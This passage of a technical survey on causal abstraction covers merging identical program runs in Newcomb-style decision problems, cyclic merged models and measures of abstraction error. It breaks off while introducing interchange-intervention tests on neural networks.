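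Beckers and Halpern give an example with the same structure. Three binary variables, Q1, Q2 and Q3, get their values from outside the model. The high-level model has two variables: the first is 1 if Q1 or Q3 is 1, and the second is 1 if Q2 or Q3 is 1. Every high-level intervention has a low-level counterpart, but setting Q3 to 0 maps to the empty intervention, which sets nothing, even though it can change both high-level variables. Beckers and Halpern make the abstraction hold by allowing only interventions that set Q3 to 0, which excludes even the empty intervention at the low level. The restriction for F is milder because it still allows the empty intervention.

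The correct model changes if the engineer can override the agent's machine but not the predictor's. "F equals A" again gives a τ-abstraction, as long as the payoff equation also uses X to determine the output of the predictor's run. In this model, changing F from "one box" to "two boxes" always raises the payoff by $1,000, whereas in the model for joint interventions the same change lowers it by $999,000. The two models have the same variables and the same state map, and each is correct for its own list of interventions, as in the example of the two groups of cholesterol researchers with different lists of diets.

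So we need a reason to prefer one list. Lorenz and Tull define an *interchange abstraction*, in which an intervention may set a cell only to values it would have had in the low-level model on some other input. If P and A share a cell, those values are always equal, so every intervention on the cell sets both to the same value. But this follows only because we put P and A in one cell. If each had its own cell, the same method would set A alone to its value on another input. The method also never tests F ← "two boxes" if f returns "one box" on every input.

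Wentworth's *Motivating Abstraction-First Decision Theory* gives another reason to treat the runs together. In its example, two instances of an agent run the same source code, and the outcome depends on both choices. Wentworth considers an abstraction valid if the low-level details of different components are independent given the high-level variables. Because the calculations inside the two instances have the same structure, if we summarise only one instance as an agent that maximises something, the details we discard still carry information about the other, and the abstraction "leaks". Summarising both instances together avoids this.

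Wentworth points out two gaps in the argument. The outcome depends only on what the instances choose, so it is unclear why correlations between their inner workings should matter. Two programs might also compute the same function without any common origin. Even without these gaps, the argument would not justify excluding single-run interventions, because the low-level model already represents the correlation between P and A through X while keeping a separate variable for each.

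### Leaving F undefined when the runs disagree

If we allow only joint interventions, it does not matter what value F has when the runs disagree. Defining F as P would give the same high-level model as defining F as A. A partial map, which gives F a value only when the runs agree, is therefore more natural.

Geiger and colleagues permit partial maps, but under their convention for undefined states, the empty intervention has no image. Every other intervention that leaves both runs free, including X ← x, also has no image, because it is compatible with states in which P and A disagree. Only interventions that set both runs to the same value have an image, whether or not they also set other variables.

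The F model therefore does not meet the literal definition of a constructive abstraction, which requires every high-level intervention, including the empty one, to be the image of a low-level intervention. Waiving that requirement would make the definition too weak. Every remaining intervention sets F, so none of them tests F's own equation, and a model in which F is "two boxes" on every input would meet the definition as well as one in which F = f(X).

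Geiger and colleagues mention two alternatives to their convention, but neither helps. The first requires every compatible state to have an image in the right set, but the states in which the runs disagree still have none. The second maps undefined states to an extra element. The two sets still don't match unless that element is a high-level state, in which case it plays the same role as "split" and F is ambiguous again.

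Mapping interventions cell by cell, as described earlier, fixes this. Settings of X and the empty intervention, which changes nothing, then have images again, while overrides of a single machine still have none. Lorenz and Tull's version of strong abstraction also requires the empty low-level intervention to map to the empty high-level one.

F must also have a value after every intervention that has an image. It does, because P and A both equal f(X) unless a joint intervention sets them, which sets them to the same value. With this repair, every high-level intervention has a low-level counterpart, and the models agree under every intervention that has an image. Each setting of F also corresponds to just one setting of the runs. The F model is therefore a constructive abstraction in this repaired sense.

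Beckers and Halpern's averaging example gives an independent reason to adopt the cell-by-cell rule. Setting one cause still allows any average, because the other causes can make up the difference. Read literally, their definition therefore maps this intervention to doing nothing, although it usually changes the average. Beckers and Halpern overlook this case and list only interventions on whole groups as having images. The cell-by-cell rule gives the result they intended. It also fits Wentworth's observation about setting one of the sensor's measurements.

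A partial map must still give the variable a value whenever no one intervenes, so it can't make every variable usable. For example, if we defined total cholesterol only for people with low HDL, medium would always mean high LDL, which would remove the ambiguity. But some people have high HDL without any intervention. The variable would have no value for them, so the high-level model would fail in the undisturbed case. F meets the requirement because two deterministic runs with the same input always give the same output unless someone intervenes.

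Like the restricted list, the partial map excludes the engineer's override of one machine. It gives a clearer reason for the exclusion: if the runs disagree, there is no "output of f" for the override to have changed. But the engineer can still perform the override and collect $1,001,000, and a model with only F cannot predict that payoff.

### The general condition

The same reasoning applies to any number of runs, R_1, …, R_n, whose outputs affect other variables downstream. A single variable F can replace them if two conditions hold:

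1. In every context, the runs agree under every allowed intervention that leaves all of them alone.
2. Every allowed intervention on the runs either sets them all to the same value or makes no difference that the high-level model would miss. In the second case, its results must match those of a joint intervention or of leaving the runs alone, both downstream and in the value that the map gives F.

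To build the high-level model, we replace every R_i in the downstream equations with F. If there is no intervention on the runs, the first condition guarantees that they all equal F, so the substitution changes nothing. It also changes nothing after a joint intervention, which sets all the runs to the same value. The second condition covers any other allowed intervention.

The second condition is also necessary if we want joint interventions to count as settings of F. Suppose we allow an override of one run, and that override has an image. If the image is F ← v, the override must have the same downstream results as setting every run to v. If the image is the empty intervention, the override must have no downstream results. In Newcomb's problem, overriding A meets neither requirement, so we have to exclude it.

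Sometimes we need not exclude anything. Suppose three computers run the same steering program on the same input and a vehicle follows the majority. Let F be the majority output, and suppose that there are two possible outputs, "left" and "right". The possible interventions on the computers are:

| Intervention on the computers | Image | Why the models agree |
|---|---|---|
| override one | none | the other two still agree and outvote it |
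| set two to different outputs | none | the third casts the deciding vote |
| set two to the same output | F ← that output | the third cannot change the result |
| set all three | F ← the majority output | the vehicle follows the majority |

The high-level model is a constructive abstraction even by Beckers and Halpern's original definition, with a total map and no excluded interventions. Here an engineer who overrides a single computer leaves "the output of the program" unchanged in its effect on the vehicle.

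Whether intervening on a single run makes a difference also depends on which effects the high-level model includes. If we record only whether the agent receives at least $1,000,000, the result depends on P alone. Defining F as P then gives a constructive abstraction, and overriding the agent's machine correctly counts as doing nothing. If we record the exact payoff, the same override changes the payoff by $1,000 and the abstraction fails.

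Both conditions concern only whether certain variables agree and what happens when someone sets them, and neither mentions f. We could still merge the two calculators' outputs if one added by the schoolbook method and the other by counting up. We could even merge them if the second machine only copied the first one's display, because the outputs would agree in every context and joint interventions would have the same effects as before. Meeting the conditions therefore shows that one variable can stand for several outputs under the allowed interventions, but not that the machines run the same algorithm.

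## Runs with different inputs, and runs that influence each other

Copies of a program often work on different data. Suppose two rooms have thermostats that run the same program f, which reads "cold" or "warm" and returns "on" or "off". If one room is cold and the other is warm, f should turn one heater on and the other off. The outputs then differ even though both machines are working properly and nobody has intervened, so there is no single return value to assign to F. A partial map does not help, because F must have a value whenever nobody intervenes.

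The readings are X1 and X2, and the outputs are R1 = f(X1) and R2 = f(X2). We could merge the inputs as well as the outputs, use a separate variable for each input, or use a variable whose value is the whole table of inputs and outputs.

### Merging the inputs

If we put both readings into one variable and both outputs into another, we get a constructive abstraction. It has the same drawback as keeping the pair (P, A), which is that f never returns a value such as (on, off).

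Merging the inputs is more useful when f ignores the differences between them. For example, the thermostats might read 12 and 14 degrees, and f might treat everything below 18 degrees as cold. A coarse input variable with the value "cold" then covers both readings, so we can merge the outputs as we did for runs with a shared input. This works only if the two rooms are always on the same side of 18 degrees and no intervention moves just one of them across it.

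### One variable per input

We can ask separately for f's output on "cold", called F_cold, and its output on "warm", called F_warm. R1 equals F_cold when the first room is cold and F_warm when it is warm, and R2 follows the same rule for the second room.

If no room changes between cold and warm, we can apply the shared-input method twice, merging the runs that read "cold" into F_cold and those that read "warm" into F_warm. But if the temperatures can change, a run can move from one group to the other. Geiger and colleagues do not allow this in an alignment, because each low-level variable belongs to one fixed cell.

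A more flexible state map could use the readings to find a run with the right input, much as the map for the two memory slots used a pointer. But when both rooms are warm, no run has the input "cold", so F_cold has no value even though nobody has intervened. The program still determines what f would return on "cold", but no run's output records it.

### The whole table as a value

The low-level model therefore needs variables for the programs themselves. Let C1 and C2 be the programs stored in the two machines, so that R1 = C1(X1) and R2 = C2(X2). The heaters respond only to which output goes with which input, and with two inputs and two outputs there are four possibilities:

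| Table | Output on "cold" | Output on "warm" |
|---|---|---|
| always on | on | on |
| on if and only if cold | on | off |
| on if and only if warm | off | on |
| always off | off | off |

Let T be a variable with these four tables as its values. It replaces C1 and C2, and the outputs become R1 = T(X1) and R2 = T(X2). If both machines have loaded f, their programs agree whatever the temperatures are, so we can merge C1 and C2 under the same conditions that let us merge two outputs with a shared input. An intervention that installs the same table on both machines corresponds to setting T to that table, but one that reprograms a single machine corresponds to no intervention in the model with T.

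T contains the same information as F_cold and F_warm together, since a table is a list of answers. Separate variables are more convenient if we want to change f's answer to one input and keep the others. Each additional input doubles the number of values a table variable can have. With ten inputs there are 1,024, however many machines run the program.

### Setting a table does not fix an output

Suppose the first room is cold, the second is warm, and someone sets T to "on if and only if warm". The first heater is off and the second is on. If the first room then warms up, its heater comes on too, whereas a hard intervention that held R1 at "off" would have kept the heater off. Setting T changes how the outputs depend on the readings, but the readings still determine the outputs. In a model without C1 and C2, setting T is a soft intervention that replaces the equations for both runs. Only the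 tables "always on" and "always off" have the same effect as fixing both outputs at one value.

Decision theorists use variables of this kind. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* gives each ordinary variable a *mechanism variable*, which sets that variable's probabilities given its other causes. For a decision, the mechanism variable is the *decision rule*, which specifies what the agent does on each observation. In Newcomb's problem, the decision rule affects both the agent's act and the mechanism behind the prediction. Setting the rule therefore changes both the act and the prediction, while setting only the act leaves the prediction unchanged.

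The paper also describes two ways to understand setting a decision rule when two agents have identical source code. We could change the physical result of compiling one agent's code without changing the other's rule, or we could imagine the code compiling differently everywhere, which changes both rules. For the thermostats, the first corresponds to setting C1 and the second to setting T. With table variables, we therefore still have to choose between acting on one machine and acting on all of them, but we choose which programs to change rather than which outputs. A joint change is sometimes easier to make to programs. For example, if both thermostats download their program from one server, replacing that file changes both.

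### A run whose output determines another run's input

In the cases so far, neither run affects the other. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Gary Drescher, one run does affect the other. The agent can see into both boxes before choosing. The predictor has put $1 million in the second box if and only if it predicted that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, would leave the $1,000 behind.

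Suppose the predictor makes its prediction by running the agent's program f on the input "full". Let Box be what the agent sees in the second box, either "full" or "empty". The low-level equations are:

- P = f(full)
- Box = full if P is "one box", and empty otherwise
- A = f(Box)
- Payoff = $1,000,000 if Box is full, and $0 otherwise, plus $1,000 if A is "two boxes"

P now affects A through the box. The model is still acyclic, because we can compute P, then Box, then A, then the payoff. Each of the four possible programs therefore has exactly one solution:

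| Program | P | Box | A | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always one-box | one box | full | one box | $1,000,000 |
| one-box if and only if full | one box | full | one box | $1,000,000 |
| one-box if and only if empty | two boxes | empty | one box | $0 |
| always two-box | two boxes | empty | two boxes | $1,000 |

The program that one-boxes if and only if the box is empty does worst. It would take both boxes if it saw the million, so the predictor leaves the million out, and the agent then takes only the empty box. P and A differ even though the predictor was correct, because it predicted what the agent would do on seeing a full box, and the agent saw an empty one.

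### The loop that merging creates

Now replace P and A with a single variable F, the output of f on what the agent sees:

- F = f(Box)
- Box = full if F is "one box", and empty otherwise

F and Box depend on each other, so we can no longer compute one before the other. We have to look for pairs of values that satisfy both equations.

For the program "one-box if and only if full", the merged model has two solutions. In one, F is "one box", the box is full, and the program returns "one box" on "full", which pays $1,000,000. In the other, F is "two boxes", the box is empty, and the program returns "two boxes" on "empty", which pays $1,000. The low-level model has only the first solution, because the predictor asks what the program does when the box is full, whatever the agent later sees. Merging the runs removes this fixed input, so the second solution becomes possible.

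For the program "one-box if and only if empty", neither value of F is consistent. If F is "one box", the box is full, but the program returns "two boxes" on "full". If F is "two boxes", the box is empty, but the program returns "one box" on "empty". The merged model therefore has no solution, although the low-level machines still run and leave the agent with $0.

Neither merged model is an exact transformation of its low-level model. Rubenstein and colleagues require a causal model to have a unique solution, with probability one, under every allowed intervention, so by their definition neither of these looped models is a causal model. Geiger and colleagues allow models with several solutions or none, but for an exact transformation they require the state map τ to take the set of low-level solutions to exactly the set of high-level solutions. With no intervention, each program's low-level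 model has one solution, while the merged model has two for the first program and none for the second, so τ cannot meet this requirement in either case.

Writing F's equation as F = f(full), which is what the predictor's run computes, removes the loop. For "one-box if and only if full", the new model is correct when nobody intervenes and after joint interventions on P and A. It fails if someone empties the box by hand, because the agent's run then returns "two boxes" after the predictor's run has returned "one box". The model is therefore an exact transformation only if we forbid interventions on the box. For "one-box if and only if empty", even that restriction is not enough, since the runs disagree when nobody intervenes. Letting F equal P does not help, because F would be "two boxes" and the box empty both with no intervention and after a joint intervention that sets the runs to "two boxes",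 but the payoff would be $0 in the first case and $1,000 in the second.

The merged equations with the loop describe a different decision problem, in which the predictor fills the box if and only if it predicts that the agent will actually take one box. Some philosophers state the transparent problem this way. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* explains that in this version, an agent that one-boxes if and only if the million is absent falsifies every prediction, so no predictor could be reliable. One philosopher responded by forbidding agents from following such rules. The paper instead makes accurate predictions depend on the agent's decision rule and not on the decision itself. Predicting what the agent would do on seeing a full box is a special case, since it concerns one row of the agent's table.

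### When merging avoids a loop

We can check for loops before merging by drawing the cluster graph of the cells. The merged model has no loop if the arrows between cells form no cycle. When we merge only the runs, this means no causal path may leave one run, pass through a variable outside the group, and reach another run. The path from P through Box to A breaks this rule.

A direct arrow from one run to another, as when one machine copies another's display, is not a problem by itself, because both runs are in the same cell.

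If we merge several groups at once, we have to check the whole graph of cells. Suppose one run switches on a lamp, and a second lamp provides the input to another run. No path leads from either run to the other. But if we merge the two runs into one variable and the two lamps into another, each merged variable affects the other.

Researchers call a grouping that passes this check *admissible*. Yvernes, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Relaxing partition admissibility in Cluster-DAGs*, drop this requirement. Their graphs may contain cycles because each graph represents every acyclic low-level graph that would produce it. They allow a cycle between the group {P, A} and the single variable Box, since the low-level order can still be P, then Box, then A. They exclude any cycle made up entirely of one-member groups, because no acyclic low-level graph could produce it. A cyclic graph can therefore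 correctly show which groups affect which, but it does not supply an equation for a single-valued F.

Even an acyclic grouping can lose information. *Invariance of Clustering Operations in Causal Effect Identification* (2026) considers when a causal graph lets us calculate an intervention's effect from observational data alone. If the grouped graph is acyclic and allows this calculation, the original graph does too. But the original graph can allow it even when the grouped graph does not. The absence of a loop also doesn't guarantee that the runs agree, as the two thermostats show.

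Some loops are acceptable. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that a cyclic model can be an exact transformation of an acyclic one that describes a process settling down over time. Suppose that at each step, two quantities each become 1 plus half of the other's previous value. Both approach 2, whatever their starting values. The equations for the settled values, Y1 = ½Y2 + 1 and Y2 = ½Y1 + 1, form a loop, but their only solution is 2 for both. If Y1 is held at 0, Y2 settles at 1, which matches the equation for Y2. The loop between F and Box, however, is not guaranteed to have a unique solution.

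### Transparent Newcomb without the loop

The table variable T avoids the loop. We merge the two stored programs, the predictor's copy and the agent's, and keep P and A as separate variables:

- P = T(full)
- A = T(Box)

Neither stored program affects the other, and nothing the agent sees changes its program, so T depends on neither P nor Box. Setting T to each of the four tables gives the four payoffs already calculated. The model still contains P and A, so it also gives the right answer when an engineer overrides only the agent's machine. If the table is "one-box if and only if full" and the engineer sets A to "two boxes", the box stays full and the payoff is $1,001,000.

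Yudkowsky and Soares use one variable per input instead. If we call these variables F_full and F_empty, the prediction in their model depends on F_full. The prediction determines what the agent sees, and therefore which of the two variables controls the act. An agent that sees a full box considers different values of F_full, and one that sees an empty box considers different values of F_empty. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version in which the agent chooses a whole table, but say that the difference matters only in certain problems with several agents.

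Their predictor is right 99% of the time. Let q be the probability that F_empty is "two boxes". If F_full is "one box", the box is full with probability 99% and the agent takes the million. Otherwise the box is empty and F_empty controls the act. The expected payoff in dollars is

0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000q = 990,000 + 10q

If F_full is "two boxes", the box is full only when the predictor errs, and the expected payoff is

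0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000q = 10,010 + 990q

An agent that would take both boxes if it saw an empty one has q = 1, so the two figures are $990,010 and $11,000. These figures result from setting F_full, which changes both the prediction and what the agent does when the box is full.

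## Measuring how far an abstraction falls short

The conditions for merging P and A require the two runs to agree whenever nobody intervenes, so a predictor that is right only 99% of the time violates them. The merged model might still be good enough to use. Researchers have proposed several measures of how far a high-level model is from an exact abstraction, and these measures give very different results for Newcomb's problem.

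Consider again the version in which the agent cannot see into the opaque box. Suppose both machines always compute f(X), but 1% of the time a fault makes the predictor's machine return the opposite answer. Setting F means setting the answer that both machines compute, and a fault can still occur afterwards. (If we fixed the returned answers instead, the intervention would override the fault too, and the model would be wrong only when nobody had set the runs.) The results are:

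| Setting of F | Predicted payoff | Payoff without a fault (99%) | Payoff with a fault (1%) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one box | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 | $990,000 |
| two boxes | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $11,000 |

Under either setting, the expected payoff differs from the prediction by $10,000. When a fault occurs, the actual payoff differs from it by $1,000,000.

### Worst-case and expected distance

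Beckers and colleagues start with a distance d between high-level states, which the modeller chooses. For example, a researcher who cares about people's height but not their gender can give errors about gender no weight. Here the obvious choice is the difference in payoff, in dollars. For every context u and allowed low-level intervention i, we compare the results of the two routes in the definition of abstraction and take the largest distance:

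min over τ_U of max over i and u of d( τ(M_L(u, i)), M_H(τ_U(u), ω_τ(i)) )

Taking the minimum selects the context map that makes the models agree best. A score of 0 means the high-level model is a τ-abstraction. If we allow only joint interventions, settings of X, and the empty intervention, the faulty run scores $1,000,000. It would score the same if the fault occurred once in a billion runs, because this measure does not depend on how likely a context is.

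For probabilistic models, Beckers and colleagues average over contexts but still take the worst intervention:

min over τ_U of max over i of Σ_u Pr(u) × d( τ(M_L(u, i)), M_H(τ_U(u), ω_τ(i)) )

The faulty run now scores 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000. They also suggest measuring the probability that the distance reaches some threshold, for people who worry only about large errors. The faulty run scores 1% for any threshold up to $1,000,000.

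Suppose we can tolerate an error of $50,000. The merged variable F is then too inaccurate under the worst-case measure. The expected distance is $1,000,000 times the fault rate, so under that measure F is acceptable as long as faults occur in no more than 5% of runs.

We could remove the error by adding the fault to the high-level model's context. The payoff equation would then use both F and the fault, and it would give the right payoff in every row of the table. So the measures quantify the error that comes from leaving the fault out.

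### Errors along a chain of models

Modellers often simplify in steps. They might replace a circuit diagram with the two-run model, then replace the two-run model with F. *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* shows that small errors at each step guarantee a small total error only under some measures of error.

The paper's example is a room with two air conditioners, each with 100 settings. The first simplification removes the effect of the second air conditioner on the temperature, and the next removes the effect of the first. The paper compares the models' predictions when both machines are at setting 100, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The divergence is 0.22 for the first step and 0.39 for the second, which add up to 0.61, but it is 1.52 between the first model and the last.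 The original model gives a 39% chance of a temperature above the lowest value, while the final model gives about 1% according to the paper's formulas, though the paper prints 0.01%. In other examples, the divergence for each step can be arbitrarily small while the divergence between the first and last models is arbitrarily large.

The paper therefore uses the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If a fair coin toss decides which of two distributions an outcome is drawn from, the divergence is the average amount of information, in bits, that the outcome gives us about the toss. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no outcomes in common.

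To apply it, the modeller supplies an *intervention kernel*, which gives a probability distribution over low-level ways of carrying out each high-level intervention. The error of an abstraction is

max over S and s of D( Pr_H[S ← s], τ(Pr_L[k(S ← s)]) )

Here S is any set of high-level variables, s a setting of them, k the kernel and D the Jensen–Shannon distance. In the air-conditioner example, the two steps now score 0.20 and 0.22, and the whole simplification scores 0.37, which is less than their sum. The paper proves that the total never exceeds the sum, using two properties of D. The distance between two distributions is never greater than the sum of their distances to a third, and putting two distributions through the same process never increases the distance between them.

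For the faulty run, the payoff contains about 0.005 bits of information on whether it came from the real machines or the merged model, so the distance is about 0.07. If the step from the circuit to the two-run model had an error of 0.05, the error of the whole chain would be at most 0.12.

But the score of 0.07 would be the same if the opaque box held $10 instead of $1,000,000. The paper presents this independence from a chosen metric as an advantage. A modeller who doesn't know what a model is for has no good way to decide how much each new variable matters, and one who does know can directly assess the actions that are best according to the model. We know what the model is for in Newcomb's problem, so a score that doesn't depend on the stakes is of little use there.

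Adding up errors in dollars takes more care. Beckers and colleagues prove that if we approximate a low-level model and then abstract exactly, we may have to multiply the original error by the largest factor by which the state map stretches distances. Suppose we measure low-level error by counting the variables with wrong values. A model that leaves out faults is then wrong about at most two variables, the answer that the predictor's machine returns and the payoff, but this becomes an error of $1,000,000 when we map the states to the high-level model.

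The faulty run splits into these two steps because the merged model is an exact abstraction of the faultless machines, which approximate the real ones. Beckers and colleagues show that such a split always exists if the state map works cell by cell. The opposite order, first finding an exact high-level model and then approximating it, can be impossible because the exact model might need a causal loop.

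### Three choices and a cutoff

Geiger and colleagues put measures of this kind into a general scheme. It needs a function Sim that compares two high-level states, a probability distribution over interventions, and a statistic that reduces the results to one number:

score = statistic of Sim( τ(solution of L under i), solution of H under ω(i) ), with i drawn from the distribution

Their example is a model that adds whole numbers and a coarser model that adds only multiples of 10. The state map rounds every number down to a multiple of 10. For 14 and 13, adding first gives 27, which rounds to 20, and rounding first gives 10 + 10 = 20. For 17 and 15, adding first gives 32, which rounds to 30, but rounding first still gives 20. The coarse model is off by 10 when the last digits add up to 10 or more, and correct otherwise. If all pairs of last digits are equally likely, it is off 45% of the time,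 so the average error is 4.5. The worst-case error is 10.

The faulty run has a different score under each of the measures so far:

| Measure | How it treats contexts | How it treats interventions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case distance | takes the worst | takes the worst | $1,000,000 |
| Expected distance | averages | takes the worst | $10,000 |
| Chance of a $1,000,000 error | adds up probabilities | takes the worst | 1% |
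| Jensen–Shannon distance | compares distributions | takes the worst | 0.07 |

The modeller must also decide which scores are acceptable. Geiger and colleagues call Sim a "distance", yet they accept models that score above the cutoff, which makes sense only if higher scores mean greater similarity. Saulus and colleagues use a distance and set an upper limit, η, where η = 0 means the transformation is exact. They also prove that, under certain regularity conditions, the limit that a learned high-level model satisfies shrinks in proportion to the error the learning algorithm minimises.

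An average of zero guarantees agreement only on interventions with nonzero probability. If the distribution assigns zero probability to overriding one machine, F can score 0 however badly it predicts the result of that override.

Recent papers still differ on which statistic to use. *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning* (2023) takes the largest error over all pairs of separate sets of high-level variables, one set to intervene on and one to observe. The number of pairs grows exponentially with the number of variables. *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (2026) also uses a maximum. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* favors an average, which is easier to estimate from samples.

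### Choosing with an approximate model

Someone who only wants to know which setting of F pays more can tolerate a large error. With a fault rate of r, setting F to "one box" instead of "two boxes" raises the expected payoff by

$999,000 − $2,000,000 × r

The merged model predicts a gain of $999,000. At a fault rate of 1% the real gain is $979,000, and it stays positive until the fault rate reaches 49.95%.

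Zennaro, Bishop and colleagues (2024), in *Causally Abstracted Multi-armed Bandits*, study how abstraction error affects such choices in general. In a multi-armed bandit problem, someone repeatedly picks one of several actions and receives an uncertain reward. The researchers measure error with the Wasserstein 2-distance, which is the square root of the smallest average squared distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. For the faulty run, this is √(0.01 × $1,000,000²), or $100,000. They prove that the expected rewards of a low-level action and its high-level counterpart differ by no more than this error plus a second term, which measures how much the state map changes the rewards. The second term is zero for F, because the payoff stays in dollars. The bound is correct but loose, since the actual difference is $10,000.

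The second term can matter even when an abstraction is exact. Suppose one action always earns 1 point, and another earns 2 points with probability 40% and otherwise nothing. The first has the higher average, 1 against 0.8. If a high-level model records rewards of 0, 1 and 2 as 0, 1 and 10, it can match every distribution exactly and keep the rewards in the same order, but the second action now has the higher average, 4 against 1. Zennaro and colleagues conclude that the best low-level action may not correspond to the best high-level one.

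In *Using causal abstractions to accelerate decision-making in complex bandit problems*, Dyer, Bishop and colleagues (2025) use the bound to narrow the search for the best action. They prove that the high-level counterpart of the best low-level action falls short of the best high-level action by at most twice the sum of the two terms. A decision-maker can therefore try every action in a coarse model that takes little compute, discard those that fall short of the best by more than this amount, and test only the rest in the detailed model. In a simulated epidemic, they used a model with a few large communities to narrow down which smaller community to put under lockdown. With a strict enough threshold for discarding actions, this did better than searching the detailed model alone.

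For the faulty run, twice the error is $200,000. The two settings of F differ by more than that in the merged model, by $999,000, so we can safely discard "two boxes".

But this holds only if every intervention acts on both machines. Suppose F equals A, and the engineer may also override the agent's machine alone. When f(X) is "one box", setting only A to "two boxes" has an expected payoff of $991,000, which is $1,000 more than leaving both machines alone. This is now the best low-level action, and its high-level counterpart is F ← "two boxes", which we just discarded. The error for this intervention is almost $1,000,000, so the method of Dyer and colleagues would no longer rule anything out.

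### Which interventions to count

Beckers and colleagues doubt that a model should always be judged by the worst low-level intervention. People who set a room to 70°F don't consider heating one corner enormously and freezing the rest so that the average is 70°F. A heater with a fan is very unlikely to produce that result. They therefore use a probability distribution over low-level interventions, called an *intervention distribution*, that gives such cases little weight. The expected distance then averages over both low-level interventions and contexts, and takes the maximum only over high-level interventions.

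If F equals A, the result for Newcomb's problem is simple. Whenever the two machines return different answers, the merged model's prediction is wrong by exactly $1,000,000. The expected distance is therefore

$1,000,000 × the probability that the runs disagree

The score doesn't depend on why they disagree. If the machines are faultless but an engineer overrides only the agent's machine in 1% of settings of F, the score is $10,000, the same as for the machines with the 1% fault.

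One objection is that this average hides the cases that matter most. Nobody chooses when a fault occurs, so the $10,000 is a fair summary of what people will lose or gain over many runs. But the engineer chooses the override, and for that engineer the error is $1,000,000 every time. The model also gets the direction of the effect wrong, predicting a loss of $999,000 where there is a gain of $1,000. Like the average risk for total cholesterol, the score goes out of date if people change their habits, for example if engineers learn that the override pays and use it more often.

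Beckers and colleagues reply that excluding rare low-level cases is often the whole point of an abstraction. The ideal gas law may apply only to gases in equilibrium, and we don't reject it just because someone could in principle arrange the molecules differently. The worst-case measure doesn't avoid the problem either, since it takes the maximum over the modeller's list of allowed interventions. If we remove single-run overrides from the list and the machines are faultless, the worst-case error of F is 0.

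This reply works well for gases, because nobody can steer individual molecules. It is weaker for two computers, because overriding one machine is easier than overriding both. A low expected error therefore justifies using F to predict outcomes for people who can only act on both machines at once, but not to advise someone who can act on just one.

We can choose the distribution without guessing what engineers will do by using the frequencies that occur when nobody intervenes, as Xia and Bareinboim do for insurance plans. *Formalizing and falsifying causal pathways of rare events* (2026) does the same for events such as a variable exceeding a high threshold. For F, this means using the cases in which the agent's machine returns "two boxes" by itself. The predictor's machine returns the same answer in 99% of them, so the expected error is again $10,000. This choice is reasonable for predicting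 faults, but it gives no weight to deliberate overrides.

In *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions*, Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras (2025) offer a compromise between assuming one distribution and allowing all possible ones. They treat contexts and interventions separately, and call a distribution over contexts an *environment*. An exact transformation has to hold in one environment, and a uniform transformation in all of them. They look for the abstraction with the lowest error in the worst plausible environment, where plausible means within a certain distance of the observed data. If we know only that the fault rate is between 0 and 5%, the worst plausible environment gives an expected error of $50,000.

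In simulations with linear equations, the robust method did slightly worse on undisturbed data than a method that ignored changes in the environment, but its error grew much more slowly as the share of disturbed data increased. Although the definition also allows a worst case over interventions, the learning method averages over them to keep the computation practical. So it protects against a change in the fault rate, but not against engineers starting to override one machine more often.

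A test can also miss interventions because of how we define F. If F equals A, the high-level model ignores P, so a test that intervenes only on variables with a high-level counterpart never changes the predictor's machine. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* compared more than thirty measures on ten simulated systems and found that only causal ones reliably distinguished valid abstractions from invalid ones, and only if they also disturbed the ignored variables. If we replace P with a random answer, the merged model is wrong by $1,000,000 half the time, so this kind of test quickly exposes the problem.

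Rare errors take more samples to find. The same paper reports that about 30 sampled interventions were enough to detect most of its invalid abstractions, but that detecting an error affecting a fraction p of inputs takes a number of samples proportional to 1/p, however complex the low-level system is. If an error affects 1% of inputs, 30 samples have only a 26% chance of including an affected input, and it takes about 300 to raise that chance to 95%.

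## Interchange interventions on neural networks

A test with hundreds of interventions is impractical on voters or patients but easy on an artificial neural network, because researchers can read and overwrite every value inside it. A network consists of layers of *neurons*, variables that each hold a number. Each neuron multiplies the numbers in the previous layer by *weights*, adds the results and usually applies a simple function, such as replacing a negative total with 0. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are mostly right, and the weights then stay fixed.

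A network is therefore a structural causal model with a known equation for every neuron. But a large network has billions of weights, and people can't see from the equations alone how it gets its answers. Researchers therefore propose an algorithm as the high-level model and test whether it is an abstraction of the network.

### Patching a value from one run into another

Suppose the proposed algorithm has a variable for the sum of two numbers. To set that sum to 9 inside the network, we would have to know which pattern of neuron values stands for 9. An *interchange intervention* avoids this problem by copying the pattern from another run of the same network.

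Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain the method with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. The hypothesis is that the network first adds x and y, stores their sum in a group of neurons L, and then adds z. The test goes as follows:

1. Run the network on a *base input*, such as (1, 2, 3). It returns 6.
2. Run it on a *source input*, such as (4, 5, 6), and record the values in L. If the hypothesis is right, they stand for 4 + 5 = 9.
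3. Run the network on the base input again, but overwrite L with the recorded values. This is the *patch*. Later neurons compute their values as usual.
4. Make the same change in the algorithm. The sum of the first two numbers becomes 9, z is still 3, and the result is 12.
5. Check whether the patched network also returns 12.

An output of 12 from the patched network rules out two possibilities. If L had no effect, the patched network would return 6, the original output on the base input. If L already contained the sum of all three numbers and determined the output, the patched network would return 15, the original output on the source input.

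*Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of such patches for which the network and the algorithm give the same output. It measures approximate abstraction as an average, with each comparison scored as right or wrong. If the base and source inputs are always the same, the patches change nothing, and the score is the network's ordinary accuracy.

The method also supplies most of the state map. Geiger and colleagues give each pattern in L the value that the algorithm's variable has on the source input that produces the pattern. If two source inputs produce the same pattern but different high-level values, no consistent map exists and the abstraction fails. Patterns that no input produces get no value, so the map is partial.

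### A network that compares two pairs

Geiger and colleagues build a small network that does the same job as their circuit with inputs A1 to A4, where B1 and B2 record whether each pair matches and C whether B1 and B2 agree. Its first hidden layer (a layer between the inputs and the output) has four neurons:

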